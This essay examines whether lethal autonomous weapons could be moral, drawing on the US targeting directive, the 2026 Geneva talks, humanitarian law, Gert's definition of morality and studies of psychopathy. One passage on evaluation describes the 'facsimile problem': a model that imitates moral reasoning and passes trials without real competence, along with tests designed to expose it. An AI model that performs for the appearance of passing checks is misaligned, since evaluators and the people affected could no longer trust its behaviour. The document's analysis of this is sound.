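# Can a lethal autonomous weapon be moral? How morality would have to be defined for machines

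## The weapons, and three meanings of calling one moral

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Diplomats call it a lethal autonomous weapon system, and campaigners prefer "killer robot". Governments have argued about these weapons for more than ten years, mostly over whether to ban or restrict them. That debate rests on the philosophical question of whether such a weapon could be moral.

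Nobody can say whether a lethal autonomous weapon can be moral until "moral" has a meaning that can apply to a machine. Many classical accounts tie morality to feeling, desire or free will, and a machine may have none of these. On any of these accounts, a weapon without the required trait is not moral, however few innocent people it kills. If morality means following the right rules, or simply behaving as one should, a machine might qualify, and engineers could test for it.

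### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Discussions often start from the definition in Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons. The 2023 edition covers any weapon that, once switched on, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (DefenseScoop, 2023). To engage a target is to attack it. The definition includes weapons that an operator watches and can override, as long as they need no further input before attacking. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new edition changed "human operator" in the 2012 definition to "operator" but kept the rest of the wording. Laurent Gisel, who heads the arms unit of the International Committee of the Red Cross, gave nearly the same definition in August 2026, in UNOG Newsroom's *Autonomous weapon controls*, and added that such weapons already exist.

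This definition depends on which tasks the person does and which the weapon does, not on the weapon's shape or sophistication. Some autonomous weapons use no artificial intelligence, and a drone whose pilot chooses every target is not an autonomous weapon. Because an autonomous weapon selects its own targets, the person who switches it on may not know exactly what it will strike, or when, or where, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains.

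The directive has a separate category for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. In an example from Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for single tanks across the area, it is hard to say whether they are still attacking a group that a person chose or choosing targets themselves, because the directive does not specify how tightly bounded a target group has to be.

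A weapon's capabilities can also differ from how its owners use it. The American company Anduril makes drones that can carry out a whole mission alone, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator takes the final decision on each attack. The Turkish manufacturer STM says that a human operator performs the precision strikes of its Kargu-2 drone from start to finish. Some analysts think that Libyan government forces let the drone find and attack retreating fighters without a data link to an operator, which STM disputes. The same hardware can therefore be an autonomous or a semi-autonomous weapon, depending on how it is used. In June 2026 the White House told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. Blanchard, who studies the subject at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, writes in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*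 that countries have still not fully agreed on a definition.

This makes it difficult to say what was in use in late 2026. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that finds and destroys radar transmitters, arguably meets the American definition. Whether weapons used in the war in Ukraine are autonomous is more disputed. Blanchard treats autonomous weapons as already in use there, and Ukrainian intelligence called the V2U "autonomous", referring to a Russian drone that can reportedly pick and attack targets without an operator. But WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*, a report by the American broadcaster NPR, says humans still remotely control the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza. The public evidence does not settle this disagreement, because it often leaves unclear how large a part a person played in a given attack.

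The Pentagon denies that its AI selects or strikes targets by itself. But a targeting doctrine it approved in April 2026 describes future systems in which AI initiates an action and a human monitors it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which draws on Bloomberg's reading of the document.

### A machine's autonomy and a person's

The word "autonomous" can mislead here, because an autonomous weapon is only one that acts without intervention, while an autonomous person, in the traditional sense, governs himself by principles he accepts. Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, made autonomy in roughly this second sense the foundation of morality.

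Autonomy in the Pentagon's sense, freedom from human intervention, has little to do with governing oneself in Kant's sense. A Harpy searches for a radar transmitter and dives on it without human help, but it has accepted no principle and could not reject one. A soldier who must ask permission for every shot has almost no freedom from intervention, yet he can still refuse an order he judges to be wrong. Doubling the time a drone can operate without a radio link therefore brings it no closer to governing itself in Kant's sense. Perhaps a machine could come to govern itself in some other way, but the Pentagon's definition has no bearing on whether it could.

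### Permissible use, good behaviour and moral agency

"This weapon is moral" can mean three different things. It can mean that people are permitted to use the weapon, which is a judgement about the commander who launches it and the state that buys it. It can mean that the weapon shows moral conformity, meaning that its behaviour matches what morality requires, whatever produces that behaviour. Or it can mean that the weapon is a moral agent, a being whose own actions can be morally right or wrong.

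Permissible use does not guarantee moral conformity. Suppose a commander sends a well-tested drone into a valley that every report describes as empty of civilians. A shepherd has come down overnight, and the drone kills him because his staff looks like a rifle from above. The commander may have taken all the care anyone could ask of her, but a decent and fully informed person in the drone's place would not have fired.

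Moral conformity also does not make the use permissible. Suppose another commander launches an untested drone over a crowded market, hoping it will find the enemy gun on the far side. By luck it does, and it harms nobody else. The drone behaved just as morality would require, but the commander still did something terrible by launching it.

Finally, a moral agent can behave immorally. A soldier who shoots a prisoner is a moral agent, which is why we call the killing a crime rather than a mechanical failure. "Moral" has two opposites, "immoral" and "amoral", and someone who denies that a machine is a moral agent is calling it amoral. A weapon that became a moral agent would be capable of murder, so moral agency alone is not a reason to favour a weapon.

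Much public argument shifts between these claims. The suggestion that robots could behave better than soldiers is about conformity. Someone who regards the weapon as only an instrument denies it moral agency, but has not said whether anyone may use it. In August 2026, the United Nations and the Red Cross warned in a joint appeal on the ICRC's website that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". They were talking about what people may permit. Better sensors would not meet that objection if the wrong lies in handing over the decision.

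### The rules of war

Moral conformity requires a standard, and the most definite one available is international humanitarian law, the rules on how parties to a conflict may fight. States agree that this law applies to autonomous weapons (The Irish Times, 2026), but they have almost no binding rules specific to them.

Distinction is the rule against attacking civilians. Attackers must tell civilians from combatants, and civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Attackers therefore have to judge what a person is doing as well as what he is wearing or holding, so a camera that recognises rifles is not enough to apply the rule.

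The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, even when the target is lawful. Lives and military advantage have no common unit, so comparing them takes judgement. One likely civilian death might be excessive if the target is a parked lorry but not if it is a gun that is shelling a town. The law also requires attackers to take feasible precautions, such as waiting until a road is clear.

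Soldiers who are wounded or surrendering are also protected, as long as they do not keep fighting. A soldier can gain this protection in the second it takes to drop a rifle and raise his hands. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, told NPR she worries that autonomous weapons will not distinguish a soldier who is still fighting from one who is wounded or wants to surrender. She based this on "the technology we are seeing", so her objection is about conformity and rests on evidence that could change.

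### Geneva, November 2026

Governments took up the subject at the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, in Geneva. The 1980 convention has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text.

The conference began on 16 November 2026 and ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Farge's Reuters report, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). The United States had proposed five years of work on non-binding guidelines. The Red Cross wanted states to prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon rather than all of them, as Gisel explained to Al-Monitor (2026): those whose effects the operators cannot adequately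 predict, and those that directly target human beings.

Under the resulting compromise, a group of government experts has two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the agreement a significant achievement and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and reminded governments that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee only a month before.

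On the Friday before the conference, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, argued that a machine must never have the power to decide whether a person lives or dies. "Machines cannot understand the value of human life," he said in a statement that the American news site Common Dreams quoted. He added that they cannot assess context as humans can or make the complex judgements the law requires, and that nobody can hold an object accountable.

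Türk's remark about the value of life is a policy claim that rests on a definition of morality. To get from it to a prohibition, one must also assume that only a being that understands the value of a life may decide to end it. Someone who cares solely about moral conformity will reject that premise, because on this view a lack of understanding would not be a fault in a weapon that reliably spared everyone it ought to spare. Someone who thinks a killing is wrong when nobody grasps what it destroys will accept the premise, however accurate the weapon's strikes have been.

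The word "understand" could also mean more than one thing. If it means feeling what a life is worth, the claim depends on whether machines feel. If it means giving a human life its due weight in every decision, engineers could test for it. Human Rights Watch makes a similar claim to Türk's, on the grounds that machines are not living beings. That reason would rule out every machine forever, whatever it did, whereas Haines's worry about wounded and surrendering soldiers would shrink if the technology improved. Türk does not say which of these he had in mind. His points about context and legal judgement sound like claims about performance, but his point about accountability would apply even to a faultless machine.

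### A mortar crew and five agents

In this invented case, a drone that has lost contact with its operators finds an enemy mortar crew in a dry riverbed. One man lies wounded beside the mortar, another is standing with his hands raised, and a third is still dropping shells into the tube. A boy is walking towards them with a can of water.

The man who is firing is a lawful target, and the drone may not target any of the others. In a poor image, though, a can of water looks much like a can of ammunition, and someone with raised hands might be reaching for a shell. Suppose the drone carries a single warhead that would kill everyone within ten metres. Then it cannot hit the third man alone, and the boy's likely death must be weighed against the advantage of silencing the mortar. That advantage depends on where the shells are landing. They may be landing on a village, so doing nothing is not automatically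 the decent choice.

Legal categories are of limited help. An older version of the US Department of Defense directive requires that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform, if it loses communications, attack only targets that an authorised person has already selected. If nobody had selected this crew, such a drone would have to leave it alone. But suppose an operator selected all three men ten minutes ago, when all three were firing. Attacking them would then satisfy the requirement, although one of the men is now wounded and another has given up. The rest of the law still protects those two, and someone or something has to notice that their situation has changed.

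Five agents, put in the drone's position or as near to it as they can get, will serve to test the definitions of morality:

- A landmine explodes under whatever presses on it hard enough. The US directive does not cover mines, according to the scope statement that GlobalSpec reproduces, though a buried mine needs no further intervention from anyone either.
- A drone with fixed rules attacks under conditions that its programmers wrote in advance. One of them might be never to fire at a person who has both hands above the shoulders. The drone cannot alter these rules or notice that one of them fits a situation badly.
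- A learning drone got its way of choosing from training on many examples. It can state reasons for a choice, and revise them when someone supplies a new fact or an objection. Whether it feels anything is unknown.
- A soldier without empathy or guilt knows the rules of war perfectly well and can predict what other people will condemn. He keeps to the rules because he wants a quiet career. If the boy died, he would sleep as usual.
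- An ordinary frightened soldier would be horrified to have killed the boy. He is also shaking, he has been under mortar fire all morning, and he may shoot the man with raised hands before he has taken in what he is seeing.

A definition of moral agency is too broad if it includes the landmine, because it would then have to include mousetraps, and too narrow if it excludes the frightened soldier, because it would then exclude nearly everybody. The cases in between are much less obvious. The soldier without guilt and the learning drone might both hold their fire in the riverbed and give the same correct reasons. Anyone who counts only the soldier as a moral agent then has to identify something other than guilt that he has and the drone lacks.

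## What a definition of morality has to settle

Two officers could watch the learning drone hold its fire in the riverbed and agree on every fact about it, yet disagree about whether it is a moral agent because they mean different things by "moral". Philosophers seldom define the word. Bernard Gert tried to in 2002, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *The Definition of Morality*, whose newest version he shares with Joshua Gert (Gert and Gert, 2025). Its definition is precise enough to show where a machine might fit it and where it might not, although the article is not about weapons.

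### Definition and theory

A definition of morality identifies a subject, and a moral theory then makes claims about that subject. Utilitarians judge actions by how much happiness they produce. Kant seems to have thought that nobody may ever lie, however much happiness a lie would bring. The two theories can contradict each other only because they are about the same subject. If a utilitarian used the word "moral" to mean "producing happiness", he would not be disagreeing with Kant. The 2016 text of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article compared this difference between a definition and a theory to the political philosopher John Rawls's distinction between the general concept of justice and detailed conceptions of it.

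The boundary between a definition of morality and a theory of it is not sharp. Some philosophers make it part of the definition that morality concerns only how people treat one another, while others regard that as a theory. The claim "Only a being that can feel guilt can be moral" could also be either. If it is a definition, it excludes every drone that cannot feel guilt, and nothing such a drone did could refute it. But if it is a theory, it needs an argument, and a critic can offer the counterexample of a soldier who follows the rules without feeling guilt.

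### Codes people hold and the code they would endorse

In the descriptive sense, a morality is a code of conduct that a society, group or person actually holds. People talk about the morality of the Greeks, or even Nazi morality, without approving of it, and a morality in this sense may permit slavery. In the normative sense, morality is the code that all rational people would endorse under stated conditions, and possibly no society has ever held it. Gert and Gert illustrate the difference with food. One can study what people regard as food, which includes some indigestible things and leaves out many nutritious ones, or what they would regard as food if they were rational and fully informed.

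If a militia admires fighters who kill prisoners, a drone that shot the man with raised hands would conform to the militia's morality. An anthropologist could report this without changing her own view of shooting prisoners, because describing a group's code does not commit her to following it. Relativists, who think only descriptive moralities exist, could still condemn the drone by their own code, but they could not say that the militia had made a mistake. A government that wants to know what the drone ought to do, regardless of who owns it, needs the normative sense of morality.

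Research on AI often blurs the difference between describing a morality and endorsing one. Gert and Gert cite a survey of nearly 100 papers on morality in AI and language processing, which found it unclear whether the researchers were only describing moral opinions or also endorsing some. *Position* (2026), a paper about tests of moral reasoning in AI, argues that researchers have concentrated on whether models reflect human moral priorities and have neglected reasoning about norms. A drone trained to match most people's moral priorities would learn a descriptive morality, including any mistakes in it.

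### From a code to an informal public system

The normative definition is only a schema until a moral theory specifies what rationality and endorsement are and which conditions apply. The schema is also too broad, because rational people might all endorse a code of prudence, with rules about saving for old age, and prudence is not morality. A definition therefore has to add a requirement, such as that the code be impartial or that its function be to let people live together.

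Gert and Gert then replace "code" with "public system". A system of norms is public if everyone it applies to can know it and it would not be irrational for any of them to follow it. Both requirements come from the practice of blame. Gert (1989) pointed out in *Morality versus Slogans* that people blame teenagers, so a moral system has to be simple enough for teenagers to understand. Nobody wants to punish a person for refusing to act irrationally, either. Games are also public systems, but players who dislike the rules can usually quit, whereas people can leave morality only by ceasing to be moral agents.

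The system is also informal, meaning it has no authoritative judges and no procedure that gives a single answer in every situation. A pickup basketball game is informal in this sense, while professional basketball is formal because a foul is whatever the referee calls a foul. Gert and Gert infer that morality is informal from persistent moral disagreement. They also point out that people agree about most cases and rarely discuss them. For example, nobody thinks it is all right to kill someone to pay for a holiday. Courts and parliaments can settle an open question legally or politically when necessary, but they don't establish a single correct moral answer. With these additions, morality is the informal public system that all rational persons would endorse under specified conditions.

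The drone's software has to produce a decision about the mortar, even if decent, well-informed people would disagree about how to weigh the boy's life against the village. Whoever designs the software therefore settles an open question, much as a legislature does, and cannot claim to have found the only moral answer.

### Why Gert's rational persons forbid killing

Bernard Gert filled in the schema himself. His rational persons want to reach agreement with all other rational persons, and they rely only on beliefs that all of them share. That rules out religious and scientific beliefs, since none is common to everyone. But they all know that they and everyone else to whom morality applies are fallible and vulnerable.

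The content of morality follows from what such people want to avoid. Gert lists death, pain, disability, loss of freedom and loss of pleasure as evils that any rational person avoids unless she has an adequate reason not to. Each person knows that the others also want to avoid these evils, so all would put forward rules against causing them. Gert adds five more rules, including rules against deceiving and cheating. All ten have exceptions, but a person may break a rule only if she would be willing for everyone to know that they may break it too in the same circumstances.

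In the riverbed case, a rational person might well allow everyone to kill a man who is shelling a village. She would be unlikely to allow everyone to kill people who have surrendered, because she might have to surrender herself. Hallgarth (2003) already argued, in *Bernard Gert's Theory of Moral Rules and American Professional Military Ethics*, that officers could use Gert's rules.

### Could a machine fit the schema?

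According to the 2020 text of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, nearly everyone who uses "morality" normatively thinks that it applies to all who can understand it and govern their behaviour by it. Morality may also protect those who can't, such as babies. This condition for being subject to morality does not mention bodies or feelings. The landmine fails it, and the drone with fixed rules probably does too, because it obeys its rules without understanding them. The learning drone might well meet it, since it can explain a choice and revise it in response to an objection. That depends largely on what "understand" requires.

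In Gert's own version, published in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy in 2002, a moral agent must also seek to avoid harm to herself, unless she believes that someone will escape a comparable harm or gain a compensating good. He wrote that people who lack this trait are not subject to moral judgment. If the learning drone flew into a cliff on command, for nobody's benefit and with no sign of reluctance, it would fall outside morality on Gert's account, however well it understood the rules.

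Gert set this condition because his rational persons agree on a rule against killing out of a desire not to die. That explains why the people who endorse the rule need the desire, but it is less clear why a drone would need that desire to be bound by it. Philosophers disagree about this even without machines. Some restrict morality to rational beings with certain human features, such as fallibility and vulnerability, while others offer a guide for all rational beings, even God. The learning drone certainly makes mistakes, and an enemy can destroy it, but it is doubtful whether destruction would be bad for it.

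Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, observe that moral theories have assumed a human agent, and they ask what happens to a theory when the agent is artificial. In Gert's theory, all rational persons are supposed to believe that everyone bound by morality is vulnerable. That belief may be false if machines are also bound by it.

### Endorsing the code or following it

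Endorsing a code could mean advocating it to others, which a hypocrite can do, or accepting it for oneself, which may include intending to follow it and feeling guilty after breaking it. Philosophers have also explained endorsement in terms of norms for guilt and anger (Allan Gibbard), the absence of reasonable grounds for rejecting the code (T. M. Scanlon), or respect for the claims people have on one another (Stephen Darwall). A language model can already produce text advocating a code, but it is much harder to establish that the model accepts it.

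But the schema identifies morality by what rational people would endorse, so it does not require every moral agent to have endorsed anything. Gert and Gert add that rational people need not always be motivated to follow morality. The soldier without guilt follows the rules of war for the sake of his career, and the rule against killing prisoners still applies to him. It would be odd to require endorsement or moral motivation of the drone when the schema does not require them of the soldier.

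But the bare ability to follow the code is not enough, because the drone with fixed rules has it. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) offers an intermediate standard in its description of a rational agent as one that can consider whether its beliefs, desires and actions are justified, and can adopt principles as rules of conduct. The soldier can do this, even if he seldom does. Engineers could investigate whether the drone has this ability without first finding out whether it sincerely accepts anything.

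### Three questions in one

The question "Could the drone be moral?" combines three others: what morality requires, whom it binds, and what makes someone good by its standard. Feeling or desire may be essential to one of these and irrelevant to the others.

Gert's rules forbid causing pain because people want to avoid it, so what people feel and want helps determine what morality requires. But the rules could still bind something that feels no pain, just as a deaf motorcyclist can break a noise law meant to protect people who can hear.

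Feelings might instead affect only how good someone is. Suppose the ordinary soldier and the soldier without guilt both hold their fire, and a stray shell kills the boy. Many people would think better of the man who grieves, even though both men had the same duty and fulfilled it. A drone without feelings might likewise be bound by morality and never violate it, but lack something the best people have.

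Someone could also argue that a being that cannot care about anything has no duties. That claim needs its own defence, and philosophers have challenged similar claims. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) adopt Rawls's political definition of a person as someone with the capacities for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good. They argue that neither capacity requires sentience, the ability to have experiences that feel good or bad. They do not think any current AI system has the two capacities.

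Someone who says that a drone cannot be moral because it feels no remorse may mean that morality requires nothing of it, or only that it would be a poor moral agent. In the second case, its actions could still be wrong.

### Four tests of a workable definition

According to Gert and Gert, the psychologist Audun Dahl wants definitions of morality in his field to be easy to apply, to pick out common psychological characteristics, to take no moral stance and to separate moral attitudes from other attitudes about how to behave. He does not think one definition is correct for every purpose. People who have to judge a weapon need different criteria, because they cannot avoid taking a moral stance and cannot assume that a machine has a human psychology.

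A workable definition of morality must not decide in advance whether machines can be moral. The survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) describes a definition by Kenneth Himma that requires consciousness, and a proposal by Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders to change the current description of a moral agent. If each side only cites its own definition, they have not yet disagreed about any machine. Wong, in *Morality, Definition of*, makes the same complaint about moral philosophy in general, where arguments take differing definitions for granted. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is more careful and concludes only that if moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current language models do not have it.

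A definition can pass this test and still exclude machines. It may require feeling, as long as its defenders can explain what feeling contributes and would also exclude a human who lacked it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar object to "shoehorning" sentience into Rawls's account of persons to keep machines out.

The definition must also classify familiar human cases correctly. Gert compared morality to grammar, which people use without being able to state its rules, and he invited readers to test his account against the judgments they already make. He rejected the Golden Rule on this basis. A householder who hears a burglar downstairs would not want anyone to call the police if he were the burglar, so under a literal reading of the rule he should not call them. A definition of a moral agent that included a newborn baby would fail in the same way, because the term gets its meaning from how people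 apply it to one another. Ordinary adults are of limited help with machines because they understand, feel and fear death all at once, so we can't tell from them which of these matters. The soldier without guilt is more informative, though people are less sure how to classify him.

People must be able to tell from evidence whether a weapon meets the definition. A human usually has a personal motive to behave well, but Charisi and colleagues point out that an artificial agent's motive comes from its designers, users and regulators, who all need to verify how it behaves. If the definition depended on something no evidence could reveal, a government would be guessing when it certified a weapon or refused to.

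The definition should also specify what counts as evidence, because different measures can lead to different conclusions. The MoReBench dataset contains scoring guides that people wrote for 1,000 moral cases, and leading AI models did poorly when researchers scored their answers against the guides. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) used the same dataset but had the models write scoring guides themselves. The models' guides matched the human ones better than their answers had, and the paper concluded that the models reason about morality significantly better than researchers had believed.

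Finally, the definition must give guidance about weapons. "A moral weapon is one that a good person would approve of" may be true, but a designer couldn't build anything from it. A more useful definition would imply that the drone must notice a surrender, or be able to abandon a target its operator selected ten minutes earlier. Since morality is informal, we can't expect a definition to give a single answer about the boy and the village, but it should at least forbid killing the wounded man when he is the only person in range.

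### Does checkability favour shallow definitions?

Outward behaviour is the easiest thing to check, so a demand for evidence may favour definitions based on behaviour alone. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) sets aside whether machines are really moral agents and defines moral competence as reliable behaviour, which evaluators assess by ten criteria. The paper considers it unlikely that these systems have genuine moral understanding. Someone who thinks morality requires understanding will object that this definition replaces morality with something easier to measure.

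*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarises a related worry that Haas and colleagues have about language models. A model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without anything stable behind it, which they call the "facsimile problem". This would be dangerous in a weapon. A drone might pass thousands of trials by treating every long dark object as a rifle, then mistake a shepherd's staff for one. Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance (producing acceptable outputs) from moral competence (producing them for morally appropriate reasons). May and his co-authors argue that competence is probably "the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale", in a passage quoted by his university, the University of Alabama at Birmingham.

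The reply is that evidence includes more than good behaviour in ordinary trials. Haas and colleagues recommend tests designed to expose an imitation. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) does this by challenging individual steps in a model's argument, on the assumption that an imitation will break down. Engineers could also vary the scene in the riverbed. The drone's assessment should change if the boy's can holds ammunition instead of water, but not if his shirt is blue instead of red. People judge one another's character on similar evidence, since nobody can observe another person's conscience directly.

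A system that argues fluently may defend a choice with reasons that had no part in producing it, so it matters whether its behaviour changes when the facts it cites change. No test of behaviour could distinguish an agent that feels from one that behaves identically but feels nothing. Feeling may still be essential to morality, but without some other evidence of feeling, an inspector could not use a definition that requires it to approve one drone and reject another.

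## Definitions that require feeling

Sentimentalists hold that moral judgement consists in, or depends on, feelings such as approval, guilt and anger. If they are right and machines feel nothing, the learning drone makes no moral judgement when it holds its fire in the riverbed, however good its stated reasons are. But sentimentalists disagree about who has to feel what, and some of their definitions are much harder for a machine to meet than others.

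### Whose feelings?

David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, wrote in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that morality is "more properly felt than judg'd of". He argued that someone who examines a murder will find motives, actions and other facts, but won't find the vice until he notices his own feeling of disapproval. Hume also described a young oak that grows beneath its parent and eventually kills it. The oak stands in the same relation to its parent as a man who kills his father, yet nobody thinks the oak has done wrong. Hume concluded from this that vice can't consist in a relation that reason alone could detect.

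In Hume's account, the feeling that matters is the judge's. She sets aside her own interests and sympathises with the people whom someone's character helps or harms, and so feels a particular kind of pleasure or displeasure at that character. The person she judges need not have any moral feelings. If a soldier shoots a man with raised hands and feels no remorse, an observer can still find him cruel, and will probably think worse of him for feeling none. People disapprove in this way of whoever laid a landmine, not of the landmine itself.

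In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith gave imagination a larger role than Hume had. To decide whether a man's anger is proper, Smith's judge imagines being in his situation and considers whether she would be as angry as he is. To decide whether he deserves punishment, she also imagines being his victim and considers whether she would resent what he did. The victim doesn't have to feel any resentment himself, and Smith pointed out that people sympathise even with the dead. To judge his own conduct, a person has to see it as an impartial spectator would, meaning a well-informed observer with no stake in the matter. Conscience therefore requires the agent to have feelings, because he has to share the spectator's response to what he did.

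The American philosopher Allan Gibbard requires less feeling at the moment of judgement. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), he proposed that an act is wrong if it makes sense for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to be angry with him. On his account, to say that a feeling makes sense is to express acceptance of norms that support it. Nobody has to feel guilty or angry at the time, but the person judging the act wrong has to accept norms for guilt and anger. Gibbard explained that accepting norms means tending to avow them in discussion and to be governed by them.

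On any of these accounts, an officer watching on a screen could therefore make a moral judgment about the drone's strike even if the drone felt nothing, although Hume would ask whether the drone had anything like a character to disapprove of. The drone's lack of feeling would be a problem only if the drone had to make the moral judgment itself.

### An argument for excluding machines

Put as an argument, the sentimentalist case against machines runs like this:

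1. Anyone who makes moral judgements must have moral feelings.
2. Machines feel nothing.
3. Therefore machines make no moral judgements.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it rules out less than people often suppose. It doesn't rule out moral conformity, since a drone that made no moral judgements might still spare every wounded man it met. It rules out moral agency only if we add that a being must be capable of moral judgement to act rightly or wrongly. That claim is plausible, but only because it requires the capacity for judgement rather than a judgement before each act. The frightened soldier may fire before he has judged anything, and he is still a moral agent.

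Nobody knows whether the second premise is true of every machine. Some theories of consciousness tie experience to a living body, which would exclude present computers, while others tie it to how a system processes information, which might not. A language model's report that it feels guilty is weak evidence, because the model learned to write from people who describe their guilt. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) concedes that she cannot prove that algorithms feel nothing, but she adds that she can't prove it of rocks either, and she puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks machines feel. That seems fair for the landmine and the drone with fixed rules. It is reasonable to assume for now that the learning drone feels nothing either, but a government that banned it for that reason alone would be relying on a guess.

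The first premise is credible only if it requires the capacity for moral feeling, not a feeling on each occasion. Even Hume didn't think every moral verdict comes with a matching feeling. He remarked that a diligent servant may stir warmer feelings than Marcus Brutus, whom people know only from history books, yet nobody concludes that the servant is the better man. People correct for distance when they judge, as they do when they estimate the size of a far-off house. A soldier who has been awake for thirty hours may feel nothing and still judge correctly that shooting a prisoner is wrong.

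### Which comes first, guilt or wrongness?

People usually explain their guilt by saying they did something wrong. If the frightened soldier killed the boy and felt guilty, he would say it was because he had done something terrible. Emotion Researcher's *The Evolutionary Puzzle of Guilt* notes that people in clinical and empirical studies often trace their guilt to particular past actions that broke a social or moral standard. If feeling guilty already includes judging that one has done wrong, it is circular to define a wrong act as one that warrants guilt. The judgement would also have to come before the feeling, so a machine might be able to judge that it had done wrong without feeling guilty.

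Gibbard tried to identify guilt without mentioning wrongness, to avoid a circular definition. He described guilt as a counterpart to anger. A guilty person tends to placate those who are angry with him, which would have helped our ancestors to go on cooperating after a quarrel. Some ordinary cases support him by showing that guilt doesn't always include a judgement of wrongdoing. A careful driver who kills a child that ran into the road may feel dreadful guilt while knowing that he did nothing wrong. But such cases only show that guilt can occur without the judgement, whereas the argument against machines requires that the judgement be impossible for someone incapable of guilt.

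Gibbard's account may even allow for such a person. The soldier without guilt could accept that anyone who killed the boy ought to feel guilty, just as a man with no sense of smell can accept that rotten meat ought to disgust people. Gibbard requires that a norm for guilt govern him, which is less clear because no norm will ever make him feel guilty. The norm might still govern much of his behaviour, such as whether he apologises or how he votes at another soldier's court martial. If that is enough, he makes moral judgements without moral feelings, and the first premise is false. If it isn't, he has never judged it wrong to shoot a prisoner, even if he can explain exactly why nobody may do so.

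### What psychopaths know

This soldier somewhat resembles people with psychopathy, a personality disorder marked by a lack of remorse and empathy, among other traits. Psychologists score psychopathy by degree, and even people with high scores have some feelings, so studies of them are only a rough test of a premise about having no feelings.

Much of the research uses a task that psychologists first devised for children. The experimenter describes a bad act and asks whether it would be all right if someone in authority allowed it. According to *Psychopaths and blame* (Levy, 2014), children as young as three say that talking in class is fine if the teacher permits it, but that hitting is wrong whatever the teacher says. Hitting is a moral wrong because its wrongness does not depend on anyone's permission, whereas talking in class only breaks a convention.

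In 1995 the psychologist James Blair published the results of giving this task to patients in psychiatric hospitals. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes these patients, whom the law classed as having psychopathic disorder. They had trouble telling the two kinds of wrong apart. According to Levy, the usual explanation is that they lack empathy, so they don't see a victim's suffering as a reason that holds whatever anyone in authority says. If that explanation is right, Blair's result supports the first premise, because people with less moral feeling were worse at recognising moral wrongs.

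However, the sample was small and the mistakes were unexpected. Someone who saw hitting as merely against the rules should say that a teacher could allow it. Blair's psychopaths tended to say that nobody could allow any of the acts, even the breaches of convention. They may have been trying to make a good impression, since patients who hope to be released have a reason to sound strict.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, changed the task to make that strategy less useful. They gave 109 imprisoned offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy a forced choice between the two kinds of wrong, and compared them with one another and with healthy people outside prison. An offender's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did, but IQ and some components of psychopathy did. The researchers concluded that there wasn't enough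 evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

This is evidence against the first premise, at least if sorting wrongs correctly counts as moral judgement. A study of 109 people can miss a modest effect, and the link with some components means that a particular emotional deficit may still impair moral judgement somewhat. But if empathy and guilt were necessary for recognising moral wrongs, the offenders with the highest scores should have clearly failed.

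A sentimentalist can reply that the offenders only knew what other people call wrong. A man blind from birth can learn that fire engines are red, after all. Several studies bear on this reply by looking at what people with psychopathic traits themselves endorse or would do:

- Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl (2011), in *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders*, questioned 222 male offenders and found that those with higher psychopathy gave weaker support to preventing harm and to fairness.
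- *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* describes 102 students who answered ten moral dilemmas. Psychopathic traits, especially emotional ones, went with a greater readiness to say that they would harm someone for a larger benefit, but not with a greater tendency to call it acceptable.
- *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a study of criminal offenders, found no meaningful link between total psychopathy scores and moral decisions, although separate components pulled in different directions.
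- *Beyond Trolleyology* discusses an online study of American workers in which psychopathy seemed to affect both what people thought society would accept and what they accepted themselves.

The results are mixed, and most come from written answers rather than observed behaviour. Still, they suggest that weak moral feeling affects what people care about and say they would do more than it affects their ability to tell right from wrong, which is consistent with the case of the soldier without guilt.

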